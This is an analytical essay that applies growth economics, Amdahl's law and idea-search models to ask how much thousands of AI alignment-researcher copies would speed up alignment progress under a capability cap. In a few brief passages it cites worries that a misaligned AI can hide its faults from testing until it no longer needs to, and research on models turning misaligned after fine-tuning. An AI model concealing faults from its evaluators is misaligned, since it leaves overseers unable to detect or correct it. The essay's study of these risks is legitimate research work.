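# Would Thousands of AI Researchers Multiply Progress in AI Alignment? Evidence from the Economics of Science

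## The question and the background it needs

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Until recently only people did this work, but AI systems can now do some of it. A laboratory with one capable AI researcher can run thousands of copies of it if it can pay for the computers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026) describes automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that Wen, Qiu and colleagues built with the AI company Anthropic to propose, run and analyze alignment experiments by themselves. They wrote that thousands of AARs running in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Others in the field doubt that adding alignment researchers speeds up progress proportionally. They argue that gifted newcomers tend to start separate lines of work, so four times as many researchers would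 not finish the job in a quarter of the time.

Three months of one person's full-time work is about 500 hours, so doing it in five hours requires a hundredfold speed-up. If 3,000 copies each matched a human researcher, the claim would hold even if only a thirtieth of their work were useful. The claim is harder to meet for work with many steps that must be done in order. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, a single training run could take nearly two hours, so five hours would allow only two or three runs in sequence, however many copies were working.

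### What alignment researchers do

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith usefully divides the field by how people can tell whether the research is any good.

Wen and colleagues gave their AARs a problem whose solutions can be judged by a number. A developer wants to train a strong model but has only a weaker model to supply the answers, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves. The strong model may simply learn the weak one's mistakes. The score is the share of the performance gap that a training method closes, where 0 means that the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means that it does as well as it would after learning from correct answers. Nine AARs reached 0.97, while two of the human researchers had reached 0.23. Wen and colleagues call such problems "outcome-gradable" and acknowledge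 that most of today's alignment research is not like this.

Much of this research is nevertheless experimental. One of Carlsmith's examples is the finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that language models became notably misaligned after further training on insecure computer code. Because such a result doesn't raise a score, readers have to ask whether the experiment was sound, whether the interpretation fits everything else they know, and what to try next. Carlsmith likens this work to biology or physics, where scientists have a fairly strong record of reaching agreement. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect the inside of a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed.

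Conceptual work is harder to judge, because people can assess it only by thinking and arguing about it. In 2018, for example, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to supervise systems whose work the judge could not check unaided. Language models able to hold such a debate did not yet exist. Carlsmith defines the category by what tests are available, not by how deep the thinking is, so Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual work because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Carlsmith thinks fields that lack such checks, such as philosophy and futurism, have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

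A research problem can move from one of these categories to another. Carlsmith lists the original 2023 study of weak models teaching strong ones as experimental work, and Wen and colleagues turned the same problem into a contest with a score. Ideas about deceptive AI that were once pure theory became testable as models improved. But some work may not become testable in time, and Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people across the board) will require a good deal of such work.

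These differences affect how much extra researchers would help. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that long specialized in alignment theory, argued in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that work close to observation of current models is easy to divide, because many people can observe the models at the same time, while work that needs a good theoretical framework is more serial. In the worst case, he wrote, the field might have to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the framework. A thousand copies could therefore help a great deal with the first kind of work and rather little with the second, and an experiment on a scored problem is informative mainly about the kind that copies can do most easily.

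### How many people do it now

The latest figure comes from a dispute over what counts as alignment work. *PSA*, a forum post from 2026, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. Its two writers could name only the Alignment Research Center, probably a new group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. A researcher who replied to them put the number doing "direct alignment work" at a few hundred. This count included people working on methods for supervising capable models, studies of how training carries over to new situations, attempts to read a model's internal workings, and tests for hidden misbehavior. Most of the disagreement is about whether lessons from present models will still apply to far more capable ones, not about the headcount.

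A tally of organizations from September 2025 gives a larger number, about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, plus about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Technical AI safety is broader than alignment research. About 100 of the 600, for example, work at METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which mainly test what models can do. The tally also leaves out many university researchers because it covers only organizations known for safety work. Even among the organizations it covers, it may undercount. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley counted 18 technical staff there, while the tally had 10.

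Earlier estimates put the technical field at about 300 people in 2022 and 2023. It appears to have doubled since then, but some of that growth may reflect better counting, because later versions of the count also raised the figures for past years. The estimate for 2016 rose from under 50 to over 100 after the compiler found more people who were already working in the field. The fitted growth rate is 21 percent a year. The supply of newcomers is also growing. Fellowship programs expect to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, although organizations report a shortage of senior researchers to guide them.

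With a base of 600 researchers, a thousandfold increase means the equivalent of 600,000. "Thousands of copies" would be a much smaller increase. If a laboratory ran 6,000 copies and each matched a human researcher, the field's workforce would grow roughly tenfold. Relative to the few groups that *PSA* names, the same 6,000 might be an increase of a hundredfold or more. Relative to the 40 technical safety staff that the 2025 tally credited to Anthropic, it would be about 150-fold. Any statement about multiplying alignment research therefore needs to specify a base, because reasonable choices differ by a factor of ten.

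### Copies, researcher-equivalents and progress

Forecasters of automated research often confuse three quantities. An AI copy is one running instance of a trained model, and the number of copies depends on how many chips a laboratory has and how much computing each copy needs. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that produces as much as one human researcher working alone for the same time. Progress is how far the field advances on its problems, and a laboratory ultimately cares about the pace of progress.

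Converting copies of an AI system into an equivalent number of human researchers requires a conversion rate, which nobody knows well. A copy may be worth several researchers if it works quickly and never sleeps, or only a fraction of one if it needs constant correction. In *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assumed that 100 tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) equal one second of a human researcher's work, and admitted to having more or less made up the number. Finnveden also pointed out that a single rate is unrealistic because AI systems have a different spread of talents from people. The same copy might replace ten programmers but be of no use in choosing which problem to work on.

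Counting researcher-equivalents is a separate step from estimating how much progress they would make, and economists and others who study science have evidence on the second step. They study how much more a workforce discovers as it grows. Because a researcher-equivalent is defined as "working alone", a thousand of them represent a thousand people's worth of labor before any is lost to duplicating colleagues' experiments or waiting for their results. Depending on how research works, the field might then move a thousand times faster, thirty times faster, or three times faster.

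AI complicates the question because it could supply faster researchers as well as more of them. One copy that thinks ten times as fast as a person and ten copies that think at human speed both supply about ten researcher-equivalents, but only the fast copy reduces the time needed for a line of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. Human science has many examples of growth in the number of researchers, but almost none of researchers thinking faster.

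### What a year of a capability cap would buy

A capability cap is a deliberate halt to AI capability gains at about human level while researchers study alignment. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes one in detail, in a scenario the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI development. Companies keep improving their systems until the mid-2030s, when the systems outperform top human experts and the companies stop. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when it would have arrived without the agreement.

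If AI capability is capped, individual AI researchers stop getting more capable, and extra progress comes mainly from adding researchers, speeding them up or giving them more time. The number of researchers could keep rising, since the AI population in the scenario doubles once or twice a year. How much progress those doublings add depends on how quickly returns diminish as researchers are added.

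Suppose a cap lasts one year and the AI workforce is a thousand times the size of today's human field. If research sped up in proportion, that year would produce as much as the present field would in a thousand years. If research sped up only tenfold, the year would produce a decade's worth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, that a decade of research by humans alone would probably not be enough to solve alignment. On that view, a tenfold speedup would probably fall short, while a thousandfold speedup might solve the problem well within the year.

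Kokotajlo hopes that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking at a hundred times human speed, might solve the problem in a few years. A billion is more than a million times the size of the present field, before counting their speed. If progress were proportional to the number and speed of researchers, a few years of such work would equal hundreds of millions of years at today's pace. The estimate therefore makes sense only if adding researchers brings steeply diminishing returns or some steps can't be sped up. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours reasons of the second kind: developers may have to stop several times and redo training runs, and a misaligned system that understands its situation can hide its faults until it no longer needs to, so testing does not reliably reveal them.

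Time under a cap is also hard to secure. One of the scenario's authors puts the chance that the agreement dissolves or loses much of its force within five years at roughly 35 to 40 percent. A single company that slows down alone has only as long as its lead over competitors. Finnveden's calculation addresses this case and finds that each month of lead provides as much labor as 15,000 researchers working for 15 months, but it doesn't estimate how much progress that labor would produce. Carlsmith argues more generally, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, that handing alignment research over to AI systems does not remove the need for time, because the systems can run out of it too. If extra copies substitute well for time, a short cap could be enough. If they substitute badly, governments would have to hold a cap for many years, and the durability of the agreement would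 matter more than the number of copies.

### Two ways for returns to diminish

Adding researchers can increase progress less than proportionally because too many of them work at the same time. If a thousand people start on one problem together, many will have the same idea, and others will need a result that nobody has produced yet. Copies of one model may be especially likely to duplicate work because they share the same training. Wen and colleagues observed that AARs without assigned directions soon crowded into a few methods. A hundred researchers over ten years work as many hours as a thousand over one year, but they duplicate less work and can build on results from earlier years.

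Returns can also diminish because of the progress already made. Researchers tend to find the easier results first, so each further advance takes more effort, even when few people work in the field. A larger workforce reaches the harder results sooner. But early results can also supply tools that make later ones easier. Carlsmith expects something similar in alignment, where experimental work could improve the methods people use to judge conceptual work.

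Growth economists model the two effects with separate terms, and the effects have different consequences for a cap. Crowding limits what a bigger workforce can add in any one year, which favors a longer cap with fewer copies over a shorter one with more. Depletion is the same however the work is spread over time, and it makes each year of a long cap yield less than the year before unless the workforce keeps growing or better tools make up the difference. The two effects seldom appear separately in the history of human science because most fields added researchers as they aged, so a fall in output per researcher could come from crowding, depletion, or both.

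## What growth theory predicts for a thousandfold workforce

Growth economists put crowding and depletion into one equation, an idea production function, which relates a field's rate of progress to the research effort going into it and to the progress already made. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, introduced the standard version to describe a whole economy. In the notation of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, it reads:

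(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology they make possible, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The left side is therefore a proportional growth rate, equal to 0.02 when A grows by 2 percent a year. I is the research input, here the number of researcher-equivalents. θ is a constant for the general productivity of research, and it cancels out of all the comparisons below.

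The parallel-labor exponent λ measures how much a bigger workforce speeds up research at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, if λ is 0.6. Jones and Williams (1999) call this loss "stepping on toes" in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* Their examples are two researchers who unknowingly find the same improvement to inkjet printing, and companies that race each other to a patent.

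The depletion exponent β measures how strongly past progress slows further progress. If β is 0, a workforce of fixed size improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If β is above 1, the absolute additions shrink too. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares this last case to a pond where each fish is harder to catch than the one before. Old discoveries also make researchers more effective, and β is the net effect of both. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β.

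### Why Jones changed Romer's model

Jones was revising the model in Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). In Romer's model, ideas are designs for new goods, and researchers produce them at a rate proportional to both the number of researchers and the number of existing designs. In the notation above, λ is 1 and β is 0. Romer included existing designs because an engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer a century ago, thanks to the design problems others have solved since. But Romer chose exact proportionality largely for convenience, and conceded that unlimited growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". Romer treated whether research opportunities were running out as an empirical question, and saw no sign of it in recent history.

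If Romer's version were right, doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Jones (1995) tested this prediction in *Time Series Tests of Growth Models*. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, while productivity growth showed no upward trend. Japan more than tripled its researchers between 1965 and 1987, and its productivity growth fell. Jones argued that pooling the United States, Japan, France and Germany to account for ideas crossing borders would not reconcile the prediction with the data, because researcher numbers had climbed steeply in all four.

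Jones kept most of Romer's structure but let β be greater than 0. In the long run, A grows at r times the growth rate of the research workforce, so steady progress requires a growing number of researchers. A one-time increase in the workforce speeds up progress only temporarily, but it leaves the field further ahead than it would have been.

The two models give very different predictions for a thousandfold increase in researchers. Suppose a field was growing by 2 percent a year before the increase, and λ is 1. In Romer's model, A grows almost 500-million-fold within a year. In the other model, it grows 21-fold if β is 1 and fourfold if β is 3, which is about the value that Jones (2021) finds for the American economy in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* when λ is 1.

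Other economists explained the flat growth rates by suggesting that extra researchers spread out over more products, so the number working on each stays the same. Jones (1998) pointed out in *Growth* that this explanation holds only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to the population. It is still a useful limiting case for alignment, given the complaint that gifted newcomers tend to start separate lines of work. If a thousandfold workforce opened a thousand times as many lines of research, none of them would move any faster, though a laboratory can at least tell its copies what to work on.

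### The thousandfold example

If the alignment workforce grew overnight from 600 researchers to the equivalent of 600,000, the pace of progress would at first rise by a factor of 1,000^λ, because only I would have changed on the right side of the formula. With λ at 0.6, that is a 63-fold increase. A problem that would take today's field 30 years to solve at constant headcount would then take just under six months.

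| λ | Pace with 10 times the researchers | Pace with 1,000 times the researchers | Time for the 30-year problem with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 4 times | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 4 times | 63 times | 6 months |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 11 days |

A thousandfold workforce at λ = 0.2 achieves only as much as a tenfold workforce at λ = 0.6. Mistaking one of these values of λ for the other therefore matters as much as a hundredfold error in the number of copies, yet forecasters have put far more work into estimating the number of copies. The values in the table are illustrative, but a meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite reports fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort, which would put λ well below 1.

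If λ is one third, a thousandfold workforce speeds up research only tenfold. On Kokotajlo's view, that would probably be too little for a one-year cap.

### Reaching a goal and covering ground

The pace doesn't stay constant during the project, because A rises and depletion sets in. To find how long the whole project takes, collect the terms containing A on one side of the equation and integrate over a period T with a constant workforce:

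A_T^β − A_0^β = β θ I^λ T

Here A_0 is the field's starting point and A_T is the point it has reached after time T. (If β is 0, the left side becomes a logarithm and the same argument holds.) The workforce and the time appear only in the product I^λ T, which we can call effective effort.

For a fixed goal, the left side of the equation is the same for any workforce, so the effective effort must be the same too. Multiplying the workforce I by 1,000 therefore divides the time T by 1,000^λ. Depletion (β) affects how long the goal takes but not the factor by which extra researchers shorten it. For a field growing by 2 percent a year, doubling A takes 50 years if β is 1 and 117 years if β is 3. With a thousandfold workforce and λ at 0.6, both times fall by a factor of about 63, to roughly 9.5 months and 22 months.

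If A rises far above its starting level over a fixed period, A_0^β becomes too small to matter, and A_T is roughly proportional to I raised to the power λ/β, which is r. Jones derives the same exponent for a research workforce that grows steadily. A thousandfold workforce therefore ends up with 1,000^r times the stock of ideas the original workforce would have built. With λ at 0.6, that is 63 times as much if β is 1 but only 4 times as much if β is 3, even though the extra researchers cut the time needed to reach any given goal by the same factor in both cases.

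The long-run ratio applies only once A is far above its starting level. In the case where that ratio is 63, the larger workforce is only 2.2 times as far along after one year and 11 times after ten. The ratio gets close to 63 only after centuries, because a small workforce takes that long to raise A far above its starting level. Economists study r because economies run for centuries, but someone planning a cap of a few years, with a definite problem to solve before it ends, needs to know λ.

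### What a longer cap is worth in copies

Progress depends on I^λ T, so a laboratory can trade headcount against time. Doubling the length of a cap doubles the effective effort. To get the same result without the extra time, the laboratory must multiply its headcount by 2^(1/λ), which is 2 if λ is 1, about 3.2 if λ is 0.6, and 32 if λ is 0.2. Depletion again does not affect the comparison, because both routes end at the same A.

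Squeezing a ten-year program into one year takes about 46 times as many researchers at λ = 0.6 and 100,000 times as many at λ = 0.2. It also increases the total work required. At λ = 0.2, halving the time takes 16 times as many researcher-years. So if λ is low, a laboratory would have to buy an enormous number of chips to match the effect of a government extending a cap from one year to two.

This calculation holds the headcount constant, but in the AI Futures Project's scenario the AI population doubles at least once a year. With one doubling a year and λ at 0.6, the second year of a cap supplies 1.5 times the effective effort of the first. Extending the cap from one year to two then has the same effect as multiplying the headcount by about 4.7, compared with 3.2 without the doubling.

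If faster copies made every step of research run ten times as fast, progress would speed up tenfold whatever the value of λ. Counting each copy as ten researchers in I would give a speedup of only 10^λ.

Finnveden estimates that a month of lead time could provide as much labor as 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. The progress from that labor depends on whether it comes from more copies or faster ones. At λ = 0.6, 225,000 copies working at human speed, or 375 times the present field, would make about three years of progress at today's pace in that month. The same labor from 15,000 copies working 15 times as fast would produce almost nine years of progress, but only if experiments also ran 15 times as fast. Training runs don't finish sooner when the copies waiting for them think faster, so the true figure for fast copies would be lower.

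### When each doubling adds the same amount

Jones's formula describes a stock of ideas that keeps growing. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, written for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt instead considers a problem of difficulty D, which is completely solved once people have spent D resources on it and not solved at all before then. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values.

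If we know that little about how much effort success requires, it is reasonable to treat each order of magnitude as about equally likely, within limits. Let x be the least effort that could plausibly suffice and y the most. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is log(z/x)/log(y/x). Each doubling of total effort between x and y adds the same amount to the chance of success, so returns are logarithmic.

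Cotton-Barratt's model has no term for crowding, but we can add one by replacing resources with effective effort. Suppose the remaining work on alignment could take today's workforce anywhere from one year to a million years, with each of the six factors of ten equally likely. In one year, today's workforce would only just reach the bottom of that range. A workforce a thousand times larger would do 1,000 years' worth of today's research in that year if λ is 1, which gives a 50 percent chance of success. The chance falls to 30 percent if λ is 0.6, where the larger workforce does 63 years' worth, and to 10 percent if λ is 0.2, where it does 4 years' worth.

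Speedups of 4 and 1,000 differ by a factor of 250, but these chances of success differ by only a factor of five, because under logarithmic returns the gain from a larger workforce is proportional to λ. Logarithmic returns don't change the trade between headcount and time. Doubling the cap adds about 5 percentage points for any λ, and when λ is 0.2, matching that still takes 32 times the headcount.

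The range in this example is invented, and a narrower one would make each doubling worth more. Cotton-Barratt also describes cases where the flat distribution is wrong. If a project includes some predictable work as well as a part of unknown difficulty, it can't be finished with less effort than the predictable work requires. Alignment may well include such work, for instance if developers have to repeat a training run several times.

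*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) extends the claim from single problems to whole fields. It assumes a field with many problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, and whose benefits have little to do with their difficulty. If researchers take the easy problems first, each doubling of total effort brings roughly the same number of additional problems within reach. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached the same law in 1978 by observing that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt grants that other causes may contribute.

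I would expect the law to be least reliable for a young field, and Cotton-Barratt says as much.

 

Cotton-Barratt cites one count of first-rate contributors that fits a logarithm in mature fields but a square root in new ones, where extra effort achieves more. The argument also fails when one discovery matters far more than all the rest, which may be true of alignment. Cotton-Barratt recommends going back to the single-problem model in that case.

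Logarithmic returns are more compatible with Jones's formula than they seem. In Jones's version, once effort has gone on for long enough, each doubling of effective effort multiplies A by a fixed factor. If we measure progress by the logarithm of A, each doubling therefore adds a fixed amount.

### How well the formula fits alignment

Choosing between A and its logarithm is harmless only if people agree on what they are measuring. Romer could count designs, but economists studying a whole country infer A from productivity statistics, and Erdil and colleagues show that the results depend on how education, wages and national income are estimated. Alignment has no agreed unit. Wen and colleagues used the share of the performance gap closed as their score, but that share can't serve as A because it stops at 1, and Erdil and colleagues recommend the formula for quantities that should eventually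 grow exponentially when research effort does.

Some of the results don't need a unit of progress. Suppose one researcher measures progress by A and another by A squared. Both describe the same history, but the second will find a β half as large and an r twice as large. Both will find the same λ, which also stays the same under any other relabeling of the scale that gives more progress a higher number. Without an agreed unit, then, a statement about λ has a definite meaning, but a statement such as "r is 1.5 for alignment" does not.

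The results about λ also hold if alignment is a problem that is either solved or not. The solution then lies at some unknown point along the way, and a thousandfold workforce reaches it 1,000^λ times sooner wherever it is. The exchange rate between headcount and time holds for the same reason. The claim that a larger workforce gets 1,000^r times as far no longer makes sense, because getting most of the way to a solution may be worth nothing. It is more useful to estimate how likely the solution is to lie within reach, which is the purpose of the logarithmic model.

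Neither model covers the possibility that researchers reach a solution without knowing it, or believe they have one when they don't. In Cotton-Barratt's analysis, people can learn from failure only if they would have recognized success. Kokotajlo's worry about misaligned systems that hide their faults is a reason to doubt that they would. A large workforce could reach a solution early and still need years to confirm it.

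In practice, λ may also differ between parts of the work. Suppose that half of the 30-year problem consists of experiments that divide perfectly among copies, with λ at 1, and the other half consists of theory, with λ at 0.2. A thousandfold workforce finishes the experiments in under six days and the theory in 3.8 years. Applying the average λ of 0.6 to the whole problem would give an estimate of about six months. If Soares is right that theoretical frameworks develop serially, an estimate of λ from scored experiments could be accurate for those experiments but badly wrong for the project.

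The formula also has only one input, the number of researchers. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) adds a separate term for capital, such as computing power, and estimates that deep learning research depends on capital much more than ordinary science does. In most fields, equipment budgets grew along with staff, so a λ estimated from headcounts alone includes some of the equipment's contribution. It therefore overstates what a laboratory would gain by adding AI copies without adding computing power for their experiments.

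Finally, the thousandfold example assumes that λ stays the same as the workforce grows. The American research workforce that Jones studied grew about fivefold in four decades, so universities and companies had time to train people and open new lines of work. An exponent that fits such slow growth might be too high for a thousandfold increase that arrives within months, when all the new researchers start from the same list of open problems.

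## Why added researchers contribute less, and which reasons apply to AI copies

The parallel-labor exponent λ combines several separate problems, from duplicated work to weaker recruits, into a single number. Some of these problems don't affect AI copies, and others affect them at least as much as they affect people, so an exponent estimated from human scientists may be too high or too low for copies. Small models show how much each problem can reduce research output and how large a workforce has to be before the problem matters.

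### Steps that have to wait

Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that computer designers should keep improving individual processors instead of relying on many at once. Extra processors can't speed up the parts of a program that must run in sequence. Computer scientists now express the argument as Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work is serial and N workers divide the rest perfectly, the speedup is

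1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose that 10 percent of a research project is serial. Ten researchers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand 9.9 times as fast. No number of researchers can finish it ten times as fast. Calculated separately for each tenfold increase, λ falls from 0.72 to 0.24 to 0.03. Someone who studied only teams of up to ten people would find mildly diminishing returns and could not tell from them that going from a hundred researchers to a thousand adds almost nothing.

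AI can also speed up the serial steps. If those steps ran ten times as fast, a thousand copies would finish the project about 92 times as fast as one human researcher. But if half of the serial work were experiments that took as long as before, the speedup would be only about 18-fold.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, explains why experiments are hard to shorten. Many computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each one. Trammell compares this to a robot factory. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times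 over.

In Jones's formula, by contrast, a large enough workforce can produce any pace of progress as long as λ is above zero. Trammell finds this implausible and proposes a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling rises as the field gets better tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining work, such as the software Anthropic has developed for running teams of agents. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than this ceiling did. If so, we can learn little from the history of human science about where the ceiling lies.

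Amdahl's law applies to a project of fixed size, but people with more processors often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A laboratory with a thousand copies could likewise test more methods on more models in the same time. That would help much more if safe AI depends on many separate findings than if it depends on one long chain of insights.

The forum post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* compares imaginary companies that differ in speed, headcount and talent. One has a fiftieth of the normal serial time, a fifth of the normal workforce and nobody above median ability. The post's guess is that an ordinary company would make the same progress in a tenth of its normal time or less. The post also describes an automated company with 50 times the serial time, 50 times the workforce and only world-class staff. A laboratory that merely adds copies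 gets only the larger workforce.

### Having the same idea twice

Trammell points out that doubling all the inputs to research may not double its useful output, because a second copy of a paper is worth almost nothing. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods.

Imagine a pool of 200 promising ideas. Each researcher picks one at random, without knowing what the others have picked. On average, n researchers find

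200 × (1 − (199/200)^n)

different ideas. Ten researchers find about 10, a hundred find 79, and a thousand find 199. Going from ten researchers to a thousand therefore takes 100 times the labor and yields 20 times the ideas, which corresponds to a λ of 0.65. Most of the loss comes late. Up to a hundred researchers, λ is still 0.91, but from a hundred to a thousand it is only 0.40.

Random picking is a pessimistic assumption for copies, because a laboratory can give each of them a different idea from a shared list. With perfect assignment, 200 copies would cover the whole pool. But assigning ideas doesn't lengthen the list, and copies of one model may think of fewer ideas than a varied group of people would. Suppose they can think of only 50 of the 200. Then even a thousand copies would find only 50 ideas. Ten copies picking at random would still find about 9, almost as many as ten people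 would, so a trial with a small team would not reveal the difference.

Copies might instead be able to think of all 200 ideas but strongly prefer some of them. If 20 favorites attract 90 percent of the picks, a thousand copies find about 97 ideas. This problem is easier to fix, since a laboratory can tell copies to avoid the favorites. Strong preferences could explain the crowding that Wen and colleagues saw among AARs without assigned directions, but so could a narrow pool of ideas.

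Trammell considers the lack of variety among AI copies a severe limitation at present. A hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, so similarity could hold back even copies as clever as Einstein. Trammell expects the limitation to pass, however, because developers can reshape neural networks far more easily than anyone can reshape a brain. AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones.

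People also duplicate work because they are rivals, as in the patent races that Jones and Williams describe. AI copies in a single laboratory would not race each other this way, and they could all read the same records. But competing laboratories that kept their findings secret would still repeat each other's work, however well each one organized its own copies.

### Searching for the best idea

A developer choosing a training method needs only the best one available, so inferior methods add little. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Samuel Kortum modeled research as a search for better techniques. Researchers draw new techniques from a probability distribution, and the best found so far form the technological frontier. In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum kept the distribution fixed, so researchers needed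 more and more draws to improve on the best techniques they had. This would explain why American inventors obtained roughly the same number of patents each year for three decades while the number of industrial researchers grew greatly.

After K draws from any distribution, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/K. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares this to the weather in a stable climate, where the chance that today is the hottest of K days is 1 in K.

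How far the record rises does depend on the distribution, especially on how common outstanding ideas are. In a thin-tailed distribution such as the exponential, outstanding ideas are so rare that the best of n ideas improves only in proportion to log n. In a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, the chance that an idea exceeds quality x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and the best of n ideas improves in proportion to n^(1/α). The table gives the median quality of the best idea, in arbitrary units.

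| Distribution of idea quality | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Gain from 100 times as many ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (thin tail) | 2.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 times |
| Log-normal, standard deviation of the logarithm 1 | 4.5 | 24 | 5.5 times |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 3.9 | 38 | 10 times |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 (very heavy tail) | 12 | 745 | 64 times |

The gain is almost proportional to the number of ideas when the tail is very heavy. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies found in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* that rewards from innovations are highly skewed and usually best fit by a log-normal distribution, which has an intermediate tail. The gain from a log-normal distribution still depends heavily on its standard deviation. If the standard deviation in the table were 2 instead of 1, the gain would be 30 times instead of 5.5. Rewards are also only a rough guide to how well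 an idea solves a technical problem.

A small gain in quality does not imply a small gain in speed. In Kortum's model, a thousand researchers make as many draws in one year as one researcher makes in a thousand years, so the diminishing returns come entirely from depletion. The Pareto case shows this exactly. If A is the quality of the best idea, then A grows as K^(1/α), and K grows by I draws per unit of time. Hence

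(1/A)(dA/dt) = (1/α) A^(−α) I

which is Jones's formula with λ equal to 1 and β equal to α. A thousandfold workforce reaches any given quality a thousand times sooner. The same holds for the exponential distribution, where depletion is much more severe.

The value of extra AI copies for alignment therefore depends on whether researchers need one idea that meets a fixed standard or the best idea they can get by a deadline. If one idea in a thousand meets the standard, ten independent ideas give a 1 percent chance of success and a thousand give a 63 percent chance. If researchers only need the best idea by a deadline, and very good ideas are not much better than good ones (a thin-tailed distribution), most of the extra copies would add almost nothing.

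The tail also determines whether many weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard growth formula makes them interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Suppose a strong researcher's ideas are on average five times as good as a weak one's. Matching the best of ten ideas from strong researchers would take about 500,000 ideas from weak ones if idea quality is exponentially distributed, but only about 260 if it follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2. So in a thin-tailed field, even a very large number of mediocre AI copies would be a poor substitute for a few excellent ones.

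All these figures assume that someone can tell which idea is best. A computer can pick the best of a thousand candidates when the problem has a score, but in conceptual alignment research, a thousand competing proposals might only lead to more disagreement.

### Computing power

Copies also need computing power for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research computing power, K, and labor, L, into one measure of effective research effort, F. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

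If σ is 1, the formula is what economists call Cobb-Douglas:

F = K^γ L^(1−γ)

With γ at 0.4, a thousand times as much labor and no extra computing power raises F by a factor of 1,000^0.6, or 63. Returns diminish, but there is no ceiling. If σ is 0, the two inputs can't replace each other at all, and F is the smaller of K and L, measured in suitable units. A laboratory that already had just enough labor to use all its computing power would gain nothing from extra copies. Even at σ = 0.5, with γ still at 0.4, a thousandfold increase in labor raises F only 2.5-fold, and unlimited labor would add almost nothing more. Whitfill and Wu also raise F to the power λ to account for crowding, which reduces the gain further.

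The argument that researchers can substitute for compute is that, with more time to think, they can design experiments better, choose them more carefully and run them on small models first. If they can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of full size, they can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. Skeptics answer that ideas eventually need tests that use a lot of compute. The data don't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu fitted records from four AI companies in two ways and got opposite answers, while estimates of the elasticity of substitution in computer vision by Besiroglu and colleagues cluster around 1.

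The answer probably varies within alignment research too. A conceptual argument needs almost no experiments, whereas a new way of training a frontier model eventually needs a frontier-sized training run. The second of Whitfill and Wu's formulas uses the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research computing power relative to the size of a frontier training run. Normally that size keeps growing, so a laboratory needs more chips to run the same number of experiments. A capability cap would help if it stopped frontier runs from growing, because every new chip would then add experiments.

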